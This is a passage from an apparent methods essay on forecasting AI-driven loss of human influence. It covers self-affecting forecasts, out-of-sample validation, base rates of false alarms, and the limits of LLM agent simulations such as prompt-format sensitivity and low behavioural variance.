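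A correct public forecast has to account for its own effect. If *F* is the forecast, it must satisfy *F* = 40 − 0.6*F*, which gives 25. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), showed that such a forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with what they read. It may not exist if the reaction has a threshold. Suppose parliament restricts AI only if the forecast is 30 or more, and that this reduces the loss from 40 points to 10. Any forecast of 30 or more then leads to a loss of 10, and any lower forecast leads to a loss of 40, so no published forecast can be correct. Jedlička's social singularity would be a reaction of this type.

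Forecasts can also make a loss worse, as when students avoid accountancy because they expect AI to replace accountants. Suppose the loss would be 20 points without a public forecast, and each point in the forecast adds half a point to the loss. Publishing a forecast of 20 would then lead to a loss of 30. The only correct public forecast is 40, because it adds 20 points to the original 20.

This lets modelers excuse any failed forecast by saying that their warning worked. They can avoid this by making conditional forecasts, such as one for what happens if parliament passes a particular law by 2030 and another for what happens if it doesn't. They can also leave some forecasts sealed with a third party and publish only the others. A sealed forecast for one region can't change what people there do, so its errors come from the model.

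### Predicting new cases

A forecast is a better test than a good fit to history, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. The modeler should set some cases aside, build the model without them and then predict them. Leaving out random years makes the test too easy, since a country's democracy score in 2015 is usually close to its scores in 2014 and 2016. The modeler should instead leave out whole countries, or every year after a certain date. The model should also do better than a forecast that nothing will change, which is right about most institutions in most years.

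Research on civil war shows that a good explanation can predict poorly. *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) tested two influential statistical models, counting an outbreak as predicted if the model gave it a probability above 50%. One model predicted none of 107 outbreaks and the other predicted 3 of 46, even though researchers had used these same wars to build the models. Several statistically significant variables were associated with war on average but were little help in predicting where one would start.

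The best-known model of political instability did much better. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) covers civil wars and democratic reversals from 1955 to 2003. Using only a few variables, including regime type, infant mortality and conflict in neighboring countries, the model could distinguish two years in advance between countries that became unstable and those that remained stable, with more than 80% accuracy.

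That accuracy is less useful than it sounds because crises are rare. Suppose that a crisis begins in 2% of countries each year, and that a model is right about 80% of the countries heading for a crisis and 80% of the others. In 1,000 yearly forecasts for individual countries, there would be 20 crises, and the model would correctly predict 16. It would also give 196 false alarms, so only about one warning in thirteen would be correct. A government could use such a model to decide which countries to watch, but if it rewrote its constitution after every warning, it would usually be responding to a false alarm.

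Those researchers had more than a hundred crises to learn from, but there are no completed cases of disempowerment by AI. Infant mortality would not identify a rich, automated state whose citizens had lost their influence. For now, modelers can only test parts of a model. They could estimate how newspaper closures affect local government in half of the American states and use the result to predict the effect in the other half. They could also use countries whose oil production has peaked to predict what happens in those that peak next. If these predictions failed, there would be little reason to trust a larger model containing the same couplings, but even if they succeeded, it would be unclear whether a loss of influence in one institution spreads through the others and back to the first.

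### Simulating institutions with language models

Because there are no real cases to study, some researchers want to simulate them. In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals act and respond to one another, and the modeler observes what happens to the group. These individuals used to follow simple rules, but researchers can now have a language model play each one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose using such simulations to stress-test institutions. For example, a modeler could flood a simulated public consultation with AI-written comments to find out when officials can no longer pick out the useful ones. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation would have the language model's biases and would need to be checked against real data.

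Agent-based models had a poor record even before researchers added language models to them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, report that researchers could almost never replicate one another's models, and that some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Even a model that works shows only one way a pattern could arise, and a model with a different structure might produce the same pattern. Language models make the agents more lifelike, but nobody can inspect the rules they follow. Many of the studies in the review validated their models only by judging whether the agents' behavior seemed believable. Even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show that their simulations were accurate enough for their purpose.

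Research on such simulations has since grown much faster than the standards for checking it. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a search on 31 March 2026 found 4,200 results for that year alone. *ABSClaw* (2026) reports that one system can simulate more than a billion agents, but that surveys of the field list validation and reproducibility as persistent challenges.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying test for anyone studying spread. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents were given the same personality in different formats. Those running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when given a plain description and 23.0% when given a more descriptive version. The largest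 difference in cooperation between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for a DeepSeek model.

Interaction between agents made the effect of format larger in most cases. When GPT-5.2 played against opponents with fixed strategies, changing the format shifted cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 when two agents played each other. Ye and colleagues found the same amplification with Claude and Gemini models and a slight reduction with DeepSeek's. A simulation of spreading disempowerment consists almost entirely of such interactions, so if one simulated ministry gives in and others follow, the cause could be the wording of a prompt.

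Language models also differ less from one another than people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that most checked whether the agents' average behavior matched people's. Fewer checked whether the agents' behavior varied as much as people's, and those that did usually found that it varied less.

A simulation that matches a society's average willingness to resist but has too little variation between people could predict passivity when the real society is about to revolt. In an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If one person needs no others, the next needs one, the next two, and so on up to 99, everyone joins. If all 100 people instead need the average number, about 50, nobody starts.

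Adding agents does not solve this if they all run on one model, because they share its errors. If the model overestimates how readily people obey officials, all the simulated citizens will be too obedient, and resistance will disappear everywhere at once. A modeler could easily mistake this common exposure for spread. Using models from several companies only partly helps, because they often make the same mistakes.

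Larooij and Törnberg warn that a language model tested on historical events may reproduce them from its training data instead of generating them from the agents' interactions. A simulation of Finland in 1932, for example, might end with the rebels going home because the training data includes that outcome. A fair test has to use events that happened after the model was trained, or places no one has written about.

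These simulations are more suitable when the agents represent AI systems instead of people. In a simulated flood of AI-written comments, the agents could be nearly identical to what they represent, because the real comments would also come from language models, perhaps mostly from one. Researchers would still need to check the simulated officials who read the comments against real officials. They currently can't use these simulations to determine whether citizens would strike or soldiers would refuse an order.

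### Questions to ask about a published model

1. Can people gain leverage in the model as well as lose it? In Sahoo's equations, they cannot.
2. What do people do when they notice a loss, and what evidence determines how strongly they react?
3. Which other models fit the same data, and do they also predict a sudden collapse?
4. Does the pace of AI adoption change when people lose the power to delay it?
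5. Which cases did the modeler set aside, and did the model predict them better than a forecast of no change?
6. How many false alarms does it give for each correct warning?
7. Do the forecasts say what would happen if people acted on them?
8. If language models play the people, does the result survive a rewritten prompt and a different company's model?
9. What could happen in the next five years that would lead the modeler to abandon it?
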